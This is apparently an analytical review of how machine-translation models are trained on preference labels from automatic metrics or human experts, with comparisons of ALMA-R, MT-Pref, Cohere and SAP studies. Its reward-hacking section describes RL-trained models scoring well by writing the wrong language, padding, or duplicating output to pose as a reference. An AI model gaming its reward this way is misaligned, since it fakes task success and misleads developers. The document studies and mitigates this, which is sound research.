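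Interference may be one cause, since metrics are less accurate on the output of systems tuned to score well on them. Small differences in quality and paragraph-length texts could also explain the result, and the test doesn't separate these causes.

Judges did less well at finding the best of the eight translations, the task that matters for the chosen half of a preference pair. In English–Russian, Gemini 3.5 Flash found the best translation for 36% of sources and MetricX-24 for 17.5%. In English–Chinese, the figures were 20.2% and 18.2%. A random pick would be right about 12.5% of the time.

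Wu and colleagues' own 2026 entry used Gemini 3.5 Flash to choose among translations by Gemini and GPT-5.4. This is also direct interference, with a language-model judge in place of a metric. An evaluation by a Gemini model could overrate this entry, much as WMT's metrics overrated Tower. Pombal and colleagues found the same effect with two earlier language-model judges. When they used one of them, Prometheus 2, to choose Chinese–English translations, the Prometheus 2 score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but the COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

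Interference also matters more when a test is easy. In *North Small Translate* (2026), Cohere reports that people marked one strong system's errors on WMT's 2024 and 2026 tests. For languages with plenty of training text, major errors were so rare on the 2024 test that the company considers it nearly solved. Differences in xCOMET scores then depend more on the metric's bias toward certain words than on mistakes. The annotators and set-up differed slightly between the two evaluations, so the comparison is approximate.

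### ALMA-R's defense

Xu and colleagues labeled ALMA-R's training data with CometKiwi-XXL and xCOMET-XXL and then evaluated the model with the same two metrics. They ask whether this is "cheating" and give two reasons to think it isn't. First, the gains also appear on metrics that weren't used for labeling. Training on labels from either metric alone raised scores on both, and scores on BLEURT, which is not in the COMET family, rose as well. Second, they argue that metric bias is hard to exploit, because SFT and DPO used the same metric-labeled data and failed to raise the scores, so bias can't explain CPO's gain.

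The BLEURT result is weaker evidence than it looks. BLEURT is closely related to COMET, and it rose in three of Pombal and colleagues' four translation directions when COMET chose the output. A gain of about one point on BLEURT could therefore reflect a real improvement, bias, or both.

The argument about training methods starts from the claim that SFT and DPO lower the metric scores, which is only half true. Both slightly lowered the scores for translation out of English. For translation into English, however, SFT raised both labeling metrics, including xCOMET-XXL by 1.66 points, and plain DPO on MT-Pref also raised xCOMET.

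The conclusion wouldn't follow even if the claim were true. A change in a metric's score is the sum of a change in quality and a change in bias. If SFT leaves that sum near zero, this doesn't show how much of CPO's 3.08-point gain comes from each. Methods also differ in how well they learn from the same data, and one that learns little from the labels will also learn little of their bias. CPO learns from the rejected translations as well as the chosen ones, so it has more information about both quality and the metrics' biases.

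A better test is how ALMA-R's lead changes as the evaluation metrics differ more from the labeling metrics. The table gives ALMA-R's score minus that of the winning WMT systems.

| Metric | Labeled the training data? | 2021–22 tests, out of English | 2023 test, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XXL | Yes | +0.93 | +1.25 |
| xCOMET-XXL | Yes | +0.27 | +1.50 |
| CometKiwi-22 | No | −0.07 | −0.02 |
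| COMET-22 | No | −0.66 | – |
| BLEU | No | −11.95 | – |

ALMA-R leads only on the two metrics used to label its data. For translation out of English, the thresholds in *Navigating the Metrics Maze* imply that its lead on CometKiwi-XXL would mean about a 73% chance that people prefer ALMA-R to the WMT winners, while its deficit on COMET-22 would mean about an 83% chance that they prefer the WMT winners.

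Interference would produce this pattern, but there are other possible explanations. The two labeling metrics are much larger models than CometKiwi-22 and may detect improvements that it misses. COMET-22 and BLEU compare translations with human references, which may favor the WMT winners' style. ALMA-R's CometKiwi-22 score also rose from its starting point, from 82.48 to 83.34 for translation out of English. ALMA-R most likely improved, but by less than its labeling metrics indicate.

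BLEU is the hardest score to interpret. ALMA-R's score out of English fell from 31.87 to 27.03, which Xu and colleagues attribute to valid rewording. Rewording does lower BLEU, but good translations don't have to score this low. GPT-4 reached 33.23 on the same tests, and SFT on the same chosen translations only lowered ALMA's score to 30.90. Something in CPO moved the wording away from the references, probably the use of human translations as some of the rejected candidates. If so, the fall in BLEU reflects a change of style, which could be harmless. We can't conclude from it that the translations are worse, nor can we use the rise in the labeling metrics to measure how much better they are.

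Human ratings could resolve this conflict, but Xu and colleagues collected them only for Chinese–English. The conflict was much smaller for translation into English, where average BLEU fell by only 0.37 points.

Agrawal and colleagues' results offer a partial check. On WMT's 2023 test sets for translation out of English, ALMA-13B-R had the best MetricX score of the 13 models compared (1.30, ahead of GPT-4's 1.48) and the lowest chrF (47.57). Among the five systems that linguists also rated, it came first on MetricX and third on xCOMET-XL, but the English–German linguist placed it fourth, although the differences were not significant. The metric averages also include Russian and Chinese, so they don't cover the same texts as the linguist's ranking.

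The results into English raise the same doubt. MetricX puts ALMA-13B-R slightly ahead of Google Translate (2.07 against 2.16, where lower is better), but the Chinese–English linguist scored it almost 14 points below Google Translate, a significant difference. Neither Agrawal and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues used MetricX to label ALMA-R's data, so this would again be a case of a related metric rather than the labelling metric itself.

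### Reward hacking

A preference dataset contains only translations that existing systems produced, and most of those are at least attempts to translate the text. Reinforcement learning is not limited to such outputs, so reward hacking is a greater danger.

*Mending the Holes* trained LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, an open model that covers about 100 languages, using GRPO with MetricX-24 as the only reward. MetricX scored each translation against the source, without a reference. Training raised the share of translations in the wrong language from 7.67% to 92.43%.

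*Mending the Holes* describes several ways in which a translation can earn a high score without being right:

- *Wrong language.* Asked for Chinese, a model translated an English sentence about gymnastics into Korean. MetricX gave it only 2.36 error points out of 25, and xCOMET gave it 97.90 out of 100.
- *No translation.* The model paraphrased the same sentence in English, for 3.08 error points.
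- *Padding.* A Chinese version added that athletes could concentrate on training without worrying about safety, which the source doesn't mention. It got 2.05 error points, the best score of the examples.
- *A fake reference.* MetricX and xCOMET can work with or without a reference, which they read as extra text after the translation. A small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, learned to write its translation twice, so that the metric took the copy for a reference that matched perfectly. It did this every time.

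The remedy adds two checks to the reward. A language detector gives any translation in the wrong language the minimum reward of −25. Otherwise the reward is

MetricX score + 20 · F,

where the MetricX score runs from −25 to 0 and F measures how well the words of the source and the translation match. If k words match, m is the number of words in the source and n the number in the translation, then

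F = 2PR / (P + R), with P = k/n and R = k/m.

Suppose the source and the translation have 10 words each and 9 of them match. F is 0.9, which adds a bonus of 18 points. If the model pads the translation with five unmatched words, P falls from 0.9 to 0.6, F falls to 0.72, and the bonus drops to 14.4. Leaving words out lowers R in the same way.

The table shows the effect of each part of the reward. The last two columns cover translation from seven languages into many others. spBLEU is BLEU calculated on word pieces, and xCOMET gives translations in the wrong language its lowest score.

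| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in word pieces | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.67% | 83 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX only | 92.43% | 40 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| All three parts | 4.44% | 65 | 18.11 | 70.25 |

The language check almost eliminated the most obvious failure, but the translations were still too long (human references averaged 62 word pieces), and spBLEU fell below its starting point. This version still got the highest xCOMET score, so a developer relying on xCOMET would have chosen the padded translations. The researchers therefore used spBLEU to choose the weight of 20.

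Each new part of the reward can create another loophole. Words copied from the source match it perfectly, so the word-matching score encouraged the model to mix languages. The researchers had to add a second detector to remove passages that aren't in the target language before matching the words. The word-matching score could also favor literal translation, but they did not test for this.

The full method did improve the model. Across 1,414 translation directions, the average score from the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, rose from 57.25 to 67.03. Annotators preferred the new model's translation in 42% of Azerbaijani–Portuguese cases and the original model's in 24%. For English–Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%.

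The researchers also used the same reward to build a fixed dataset. They sampled 32 translations of each source, kept the one with the highest reward and trained on the selected translations with SFT. Average xCOMET rose from 64.97 to 67.27, compared with 71.34 for reinforcement learning. The gain from fixed data is smaller, but a developer can inspect the chosen translations before training starts.

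Reference-based metrics have similar weaknesses. According to Pombal and colleagues, a 2023 study by Yan and colleagues, *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, found that models trained to maximize BLEURT can produce absurd translations with high scores. This is another reason not to treat BLEURT as a neutral check on ALMA-R.

### Unfamiliar languages and kinds of text

A metric can also mislabel translations because they differ from its training data, even if no system has been optimized for it. In 2025, WMT's organizers considered the neural metrics and judges too unproven for Bhojpuri and Maasai, so they ranked systems for those languages by chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words. Kocmi and colleagues point out that chrF++ often agrees poorly with human judgments.

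Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked much lower when the metric changed. In English–Bhojpuri it came 21st of 35, with a chrF++ score of 28.8 against 40.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This doesn't prove that the other rankings overstated its quality, because the model may be worse at Bhojpuri than at Czech.

Such languages pose a harder problem for preference data because chrF++ needs a human reference, and that reference always scores highest if it is also a candidate. A developer who wants preference pairs for Bhojpuri may have no usable automatic label.

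Speech causes a different kind of error. WMT's speech texts are automatic transcripts, which contain mistakes, but systems may also use the original recording. If the speaker says "sheep" and the transcript has "ship", a system that uses the recording can translate "sheep" correctly, but a metric that uses only the transcript will count this as an error. A preference label from that metric would reject the correct translation. In 2024, speech had the lowest human scores of any domain. The best system in each language pair averaged 90.0 on speech and between 93.0 and 93.8 on news, literature and social media.

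Text length may also matter, because researchers have mostly established the reliability of metrics on single sentences, while WMT now applies them to paragraphs of about 100 words. Scoring paragraphs separately also misses inconsistencies between them, such as a name that changes spelling halfway through a story. Training on such labels therefore doesn't reward a model for keeping a long text consistent.

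## Human labels and metric labels compared as training data

A direct comparison would train one model on expert labels and another on a metric's labels for the same pairs of translations, then ask people which model translates better. None of the studies behind ALMA-R, MT-Pref and MAPLE (which has only human scores) did this. Xu and colleagues came closest when they added human-judged pairs to ALMA-R's metric-labeled triplets, which barely changed the scores.

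### ALMA-R with and without human-judged pairs

For the human-judged pairs, Xu and colleagues took English sentences from Wikipedia and translated each with Google Translate and GPT-4. People then chose the better translation or called a tie. There are 1,056 pairs for each of two directions:

| | Google Translate preferred | GPT-4 preferred | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 418 | 435 | 203 (19%) |
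| English–Chinese | 362 | 412 | 282 (27%) |

The researchers dropped the ties, which left 853 German and 774 Chinese pairs. They trained ALMA-13B-LoRA with CPO twice, once on the triplets alone and once on the triplets and the human pairs together. They released the second version as ALMA-R. The table shows each score without and with the human pairs.

| Translation | CometKiwi-22 | CometKiwi-XXL | xCOMET-XXL |
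|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 83.43 → 83.28 | 84.63 → 84.25 | 97.56 → 97.48 |
| English–Chinese | 82.15 → 82.25 | 84.08 → 84.32 | 91.59 → 92.03 |
| Out of English, average | 83.33 → 83.34 | 85.75 → 85.74 | 93.95 → 94.05 |
| Into English, average | 81.40 → 81.33 | 82.55 → 82.43 | 89.26 → 89.11 |

Translation into German got slightly worse and translation into Chinese slightly better. The thresholds in *Navigating the Metrics Maze* imply that people would agree with even the larger change only about 60% of the time. The changes were small even though the human pairs made up 30% of the English–German pairs and 28% of the English–Chinese ones.

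Xu and colleagues suggest that the effect was small because of the many ties and possible bias among the raters. They mention cases where one of them thought GPT-4's translation was better but the rater chose Google's. The ties reduced the number of usable pairs but can't have affected training in any other way. When a researcher and a rater disagree, either may be wrong.

The choice of evaluation metrics is a bigger problem. Two of the three had also been used to label the triplets, and the third belongs to the same family. Suppose experts and the labeling metric agree on 65% of pairs, roughly the rate for MT-Pref's metric. Of every 100 expert labels, 65 would then train the model toward the metric's choice and 35 away from it, a net of 30. All 100 of the metric's own labels would train the model toward its choice. Judged by that metric, expert labels would look less than a third as useful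 as the metric's own, even if the experts were always right.

The human pairs also differ from the triplets in their source texts and candidate systems. Neither candidate in a human pair came from ALMA, so the rejected translations did not necessarily contain mistakes that ALMA makes. Adding these pairs did not raise metric scores, but the experiment can't show whether people would have preferred the resulting translations.

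### People's ratings of ALMA-R

Xu and colleagues asked people to compare ALMA-R with the model it started from. They drew 400 of the 1,875 sentences in WMT's 2022 Chinese–English test. Four bilingual speakers each scored both translations of 100 sentences from 0 to 6, without knowing which model had produced which.

The average score rose from 4.86 to 5.16, equivalent to 5 points on a 100-point scale. The two translations tied in 40.3% of cases. The published win rates count a tie as a win for both models. With ties removed, ALMA-R's translation was better for about 150 sentences and the original model's for 89. Chance would very rarely produce such an uneven split, so training mostly on metric labels did improve these translations in the judgment of human raters.

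In the same translation direction, BLEU fell from 25.46 to 23.23. People preferred the newer version, even though a drop of that size between two versions of one system usually means they prefer the older one. This supports Xu and colleagues' argument that ALMA-R's lower BLEU scores reflect valid rewording, at least for Chinese–English.

It is less clear how far the result extends to other languages. Of the five directions into English, Chinese–English gained the most on both CometKiwi-XXL and BLEURT. Its CometKiwi-XXL gain was 2.76 points, while none of the other four gained more than 0.8. People may therefore notice less improvement in the other four. Nobody rated translations out of English, where both the metric gains and the BLEU losses were larger.

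The human evaluation also does not show how much the rejected translations contributed, because the raters did not see output from the model trained by SFT on the chosen translations alone. That model achieved 59% of the Chinese–English gain on CometKiwi-XXL and 44% of the gain on xCOMET-XXL.

### Agreement with experts in MT-Pref

The only human check on the models trained on MT-Pref tests whether a model gives higher probability to the linguists' favorite translation than to the one they rated lowest. Agrawal and colleagues found that CPO raised TowerInstruct-7B's agreement with the linguists from 53.25% to 59.50%, and that SFT on the chosen translations alone achieved most of that gain.

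The larger TowerInstruct-13B's agreement hardly changed. It started at 59.50%, fell to 57.25% after SFT and reached 60.25% after CPO, a gain of three test pairs out of 400 over the original model. Training on metric labels seems to have raised the smaller model to the larger one's level of agreement, but not to have raised either model much beyond it.

In this test, TowerInstruct-7B wrote one of the five translations of every source. Models tend to give high probability to their own output, so its ranking would tend to differ from the linguist's when the linguist rated that translation lowest. A rise in agreement could therefore mean that the model has become better at recognizing quality, or only that training has reduced its bias toward its own wording.

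### Post-edits as preferences

Human preferences can be collected without asking people to choose between two finished translations. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2024) uses corrections that translators had already made to machine output, with the corrected version as the chosen translation. The label should nearly always be right because the editor made the correction to improve the original.

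The data came from earlier WMT competitions in automatic post-editing. It included 7,000 English–German examples from Wikipedia and 9,290 English–Russian examples from Microsoft Office localization. Editors left 6.4% of the German translations and 56.7% of the Russian ones unchanged. An unchanged translation provides no preference but is still usable for SFT.

The researchers trained TowerBase, an earlier-stage Tower model not yet trained to follow instructions, with a relative of DPO named identity preference optimization (IPO). If g is the gap between the two log ratios in the DPO loss, IPO minimizes

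(g − 1/(2β))².

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected translations widens, while IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap. Berger and colleagues considered IPO more suitable for preferences that are certain. They also tested a version of IPO with an added likelihood term, as in CPO.

The table shows how often the trained model gave the corrected translation a higher probability than the original, on test pairs that the editor had changed. The MetricX scores do not use a reference, and lower is better.

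| Training | German, correction more probable | Russian, correction more probable | German, MetricX | Russian, MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.80% | 59.49% | 1.42 | 8.16 |
| SFT on corrections | 61.65% | 57.22% | 1.18 | 1.42 |
| IPO | 68.27% | 62.28% | 0.95 | 5.33 |
| SFT, then IPO | 69.87% | 63.04% | 0.95 | 1.33 |
| SFT, then IPO with likelihood term | 69.34% | 68.35% | 0.96 | 1.26 |

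SFT had little effect on the model's preferences, because raising the probability of a correction also raised that of the nearly identical original. IPO separated the two, and agreement in German rose by 12 points in total. The Russian model first needed SFT to learn the task, because before training it often translated the instructions and ignored the source text.

Preference training raised agreement by only one point over SFT in MT-Pref, but by eight points in Berger and colleagues' German test. Berger and colleagues' test is easier, because its pairs come from the same translation system and the same kind of editing as the training pairs. A model can therefore do well by learning to avoid patterns typical of that system's output. In MT-Pref, linguists rated translations on which the trained models had received no human feedback.

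Human labels also have an advantage in evaluation. MetricX wasn't used to create these pairs, so the improvement in MetricX scores is better evidence than a rise in ALMA-R's scores on the metrics that labeled its training pairs. However, the researchers still used a metric, xCOMET-XL, to decide when to stop training, and they didn't have people evaluate the results.

A metric might have labeled most of these pairs correctly. On the German test set, the corrections averaged 95.55 on xCOMET-XL and the originals 92.78. The editors may therefore have contributed mainly by writing better translations, not by labeling them. A metric can only compare translations it is given, so the corrections are harder to replace than a preference between two existing candidates.

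### Terms that depend on company style

Some preferences depend on information that is not in the source text. *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* (Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues, 2025) studies technical terms at the software company SAP. SAP's dictionary lists 27 German translations of "transfer", which can mean delivering goods, transmitting data or forwarding a phone call. The right translation depends on the context and on the company's style guides.

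The researchers searched years of English–German corrections for cases where an editor had replaced one valid dictionary term with another. They found 123,518 such cases for training. In the test set, an ambiguous term has nearly five possible translations on average, and picking one at random would match the editor's choice 24.9% of the time.

| Model | Same term as the editor | COMET |
|---|---|---|
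| TowerBase-7B | 36.1% | 78.72 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.5% | 82.58 |
| GPT-4.1 with the dictionary | 37.1% | 82.24 |
| TowerBase-7B, SFT on corrections | 53.7% | 83.14 |
| The same, then SFT with extra weight on terms | 55.8% | 83.01 |
| The same, then SFT and preference training, both with extra weight on terms | 56.3% | 83.03 |

GPT-4.1 used a valid dictionary term 86.9% of the time, and 98.2% with the dictionary in its prompt, but often not the one the editor chose. These choices hardly affect COMET scores. GPT-4.1 trails the fine-tuned model by 10 points in terminology but by only 0.56 on COMET, even though this version of COMET was tuned on SAP's own ratings and used reference translations. A quality estimation (QE) metric, which has no reference, would use even less information about which term SAP prefers.

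Most of the benefit of the human corrections came from imitating them, with SFT accounting for 17.6 of the 20.2 points gained. Adding the rejected translations gave only half a point more than SFT with extra weight on terms. It may be impossible for any model to reach 100% on this test, because different SAP editors sometimes choose different terms.

### Where recent systems get their labels

Developers of commercial systems can obtain human preferences as a by-product of other work. For *Tower+*, Rei and colleagues reused linguists' corrections of Tower-v2 output and direct choices between translations from the company's earlier quality evaluations. The remaining translation pairs have automatic labels. The researchers do not report what share of the pairs have human labels or test the effect of those pairs separately.

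Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026) obtains its preference pairs without human raters. Its main method imitates post-editing:

1. The model being trained translates a text.
2. A second model marks the errors. If it finds none, the text is too easy and is left out.
3. A third model corrects the errors.
4. The last two steps repeat until no major error remains, for at most ten rounds.

The corrected version is the chosen translation and the first draft is the rejected one. As with human corrections, the two share most of their wording. Unlike a fixed archive of human corrections, the drafts contain the current model's own mistakes.

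On WMT's 2025 test, a language-model judge scored the system at 76.2 before DPO on these pairs and 80.1 after it. Reinforcement learning with a judge as the reward then left the average at 80.0 but made translation worse in a few smaller languages, which Cohere attributes to the judge being weak in those languages. A short final round of DPO reversed these losses and raised the average to 81.8.

All of these scores come from a language-model judge, the same kind of evaluator that produced the training data. On WMT's 2026 test, another judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave the specialized system 83.6 and Command A+, Cohere's general model built on the same foundation, 76.5. But on an expanded version of the 2024 test, xCOMET-XL scored the specialized system slightly lower than Command A+, at 80.6 to 81.0. The difference could come from metric interference, from the older test, which Cohere considers nearly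 solved, or from xCOMET's weakness at judging strong translations.

People still influenced the training indirectly. Cohere compared possible metrics with human ratings of 24,000 translated segments in ten languages. Its best judge prompt was 51.0% accurate on pairs of translations, including ties, while xCOMET-XL was 44.9% accurate. In human evaluation, an early version of the model also had trouble with tone, formality and idioms, so Cohere created synthetic training data for these problems.

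Cohere also reports that a model trained to find translation errors improved only marginally when it learned from human annotations alone. The company suspects that the annotators were inconsistent, and it switched to annotations from a strong judge. The experiment concerned error detection rather than translation, but inconsistent labels cause problems in both tasks.

Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026) does not explain how its training data was labeled. For video games, however, Tencent worked with the team behind *Honor of Kings* to collect specialized training data and set up human evaluation. In that evaluation, 0.08% of Hy-MT3's translations had a terminology error, compared with 0.54% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Like SAP, Tencent brought in people for a task where correctness depends on a company's own vocabulary.

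### Combining the two kinds of label

One combination is to train a metric on human preferences and let it label everything else. The usual model for this, named after Bradley and Terry, gives each translation a score r(x, y) and sets the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ at

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

ReMedy, a metric Shaomu Tan and Christof Monz introduced in 2025, is built this way, with pairs derived from existing human ratings. Such a metric learns to rank translations, which is what preference labels require. But the human judgments don't have to be collected as comparisons. Berger and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Kreutzer and colleagues in which people were more consistent when rating translations on a 5-point scale than when comparing two. A reward model trained on the ratings also produced better translation systems than one trained on the comparisons.

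Another option is to pay experts only for pairs on which two metrics disagree. Suppose each metric is right 70% of the time and the experts 80%. If the two metrics disagree on 20% of pairs, they must both be right on 60% and both wrong on 20%. Sending the disputed pairs to experts makes

0.60 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 76%

of the labels correct. For a dataset of MT-Pref's size, that means 3,600 pairs. At about 40 seconds per translation and $20 an hour, the experts would need 80 hours and cost $1,600, a fifth of the price of having them judge every pair. The weakness is the 20% of pairs on which both metrics are wrong, because no expert ever looks at them. Metrics that share training data and base models are likely to have many such pairs.

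*Prediction-powered estimation* combines a small number of human ratings with a large number of metric scores. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply it to comparing translation systems. People rate both systems' translations of a few texts, while a metric scores these and many more. The estimated difference between the systems is

h + λ(m₂ − m₁),

where h is the average human difference on the rated texts, m₁ is the average metric difference on the same texts, m₂ is the average metric difference on the unrated texts, and λ sets how much the metric counts.

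Suppose we compare a model trained on metric labels with one trained on expert labels. On 100 rated texts, people put the metric-trained model ahead by 2 points and the metric puts it ahead by 5. On 900 other texts, the metric puts it ahead by only 4. The rated texts apparently happened to suit that model, so the estimate should be a little lower than 2. If both kinds of difference have a standard deviation of 10 points across texts and a correlation of 0.5, the best λ is 0.45, and the estimate is

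2 + 0.45 × (4 − 5) = 1.55.

The standard error falls from 1.0 to 0.88, as if people had rated 129 texts instead of 100. If the metric overrates the metric-trained model by the same amount on every text, the error cancels because it raises m₁ and m₂ equally. The method therefore gives an unbiased estimate even when a metric helped to train one of the systems, as long as the rated texts are a random sample.

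When many unrated texts are available, the share of human ratings saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the human and metric score differences for two systems. A correlation of 0.5 saves about 25% of the ratings, and one of 0.3 saves about 9%. Gao and colleagues propose ranking metrics by this saving. The correlation has to hold for the two systems being compared, and it may be low if both translate well.

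Gao and colleagues use the method for evaluation, but it could also work for a training loss. A developer would calculate the average loss with metric labels on all pairs, then correct it using the pairs that experts had also labeled. Only pairs on which the expert and the metric disagree would contribute to the correction. With only a few hundred of these, the correction could add more noise than it removes.

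### The case for replacing expert labels

The argument for metric labels does not require metrics to be as accurate as experts. If label errors are random, they average out, and metric labels cost so little that a developer can simply collect more. Earlier estimates put experts at about 80% accuracy on hard pairs and COMET at about 72% in one study. For a label that is right with probability p, the number needed to reach a given level of certainty is proportional to

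p(1 − p) / (2p − 1)².

By this formula, 2.3 metric labels are as useful for training as one expert label. A developer who can afford 2,000 expert labels can easily produce far more than the 4,600 metric labels needed to match them.

Experts may be losing even their advantage in accuracy. In Tencent's test, an automatic judge agreed with the gold standard on more pairs than seven of ten professional annotators did. Automatic judges can also label a model's latest mistakes within minutes, so they suit reinforcement learning. Expert labels collected for last year's model identify mistakes that the new model may no longer make.

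The results from trained models support this view. People preferred ALMA-R to its predecessor, and preferred the output of M²PO and the reinforcement-learning method in *Mending the Holes* to that of the original models. Cohere obtained its largest gains in translation quality without human preference labels. Human data added little where developers had it, as with ALMA-R's extra pairs and Cohere's error annotations. If experts disagree about which of two good translations is better, a model may have little to gain from learning one expert's choice.

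### The case for keeping them

The calculation above assumes that errors are random, but metrics make systematic ones. If a metric scores the wrong translation higher in 60% of the pairs that involve, for example, a polite form of address, more labels only make the model more likely to learn the wrong preference. Experts have biases too, but a developer can hire different experts or discuss the guidelines with them. Switching to another metric helps less if both were trained on the same ratings, because their errors are less independent.

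Experts also have knowledge that metrics lack, such as a client's vocabulary or the tone that suits its customers. In the SAP study, TowerBase-7B trained on editors' corrections matched the editors' terms far more often than GPT-4.1, a much stronger general model. At Cohere, human evaluation exposed the problems with tone and idioms.

The evidence that human labels add little is also weak. ALMA-R's evaluation used the same metrics as its labeling, so it would undervalue any expert label that conflicted with them. Automatic labels still depend on people. Tencent's gold standard came from revised human scores, and Cohere needed 24,000 human ratings to choose its judge. Old ratings become less informative as translation systems improve. In languages with few ratings, developers may not discover that a judge is unreliable until it has damaged the model.

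Inconsistency among experts is a reason to improve their labels rather than abandon them. Several experts can judge the same pair, and they can score how much better one translation is than the other. Such scores helped considerably in the MAPLE experiments, whereas ALMA-R's human labels recorded only which translation was preferred.

A proper test of human labels against metric labels would be affordable, at roughly $1,500 in expert pay for one translation direction. Experts could relabel 2,000 metric-labeled pairs in about 44 hours at the pace of MT-Pref's linguists. A developer would then train one model on each set of labels and have people compare the two models' translations. If 40% of the comparisons were ties, as in ALMA-R's evaluation, about 1,300 sentences would give an 80% chance of detecting a 55–45 split among the non-tied comparisons. The comparisons would take another 29 hours.
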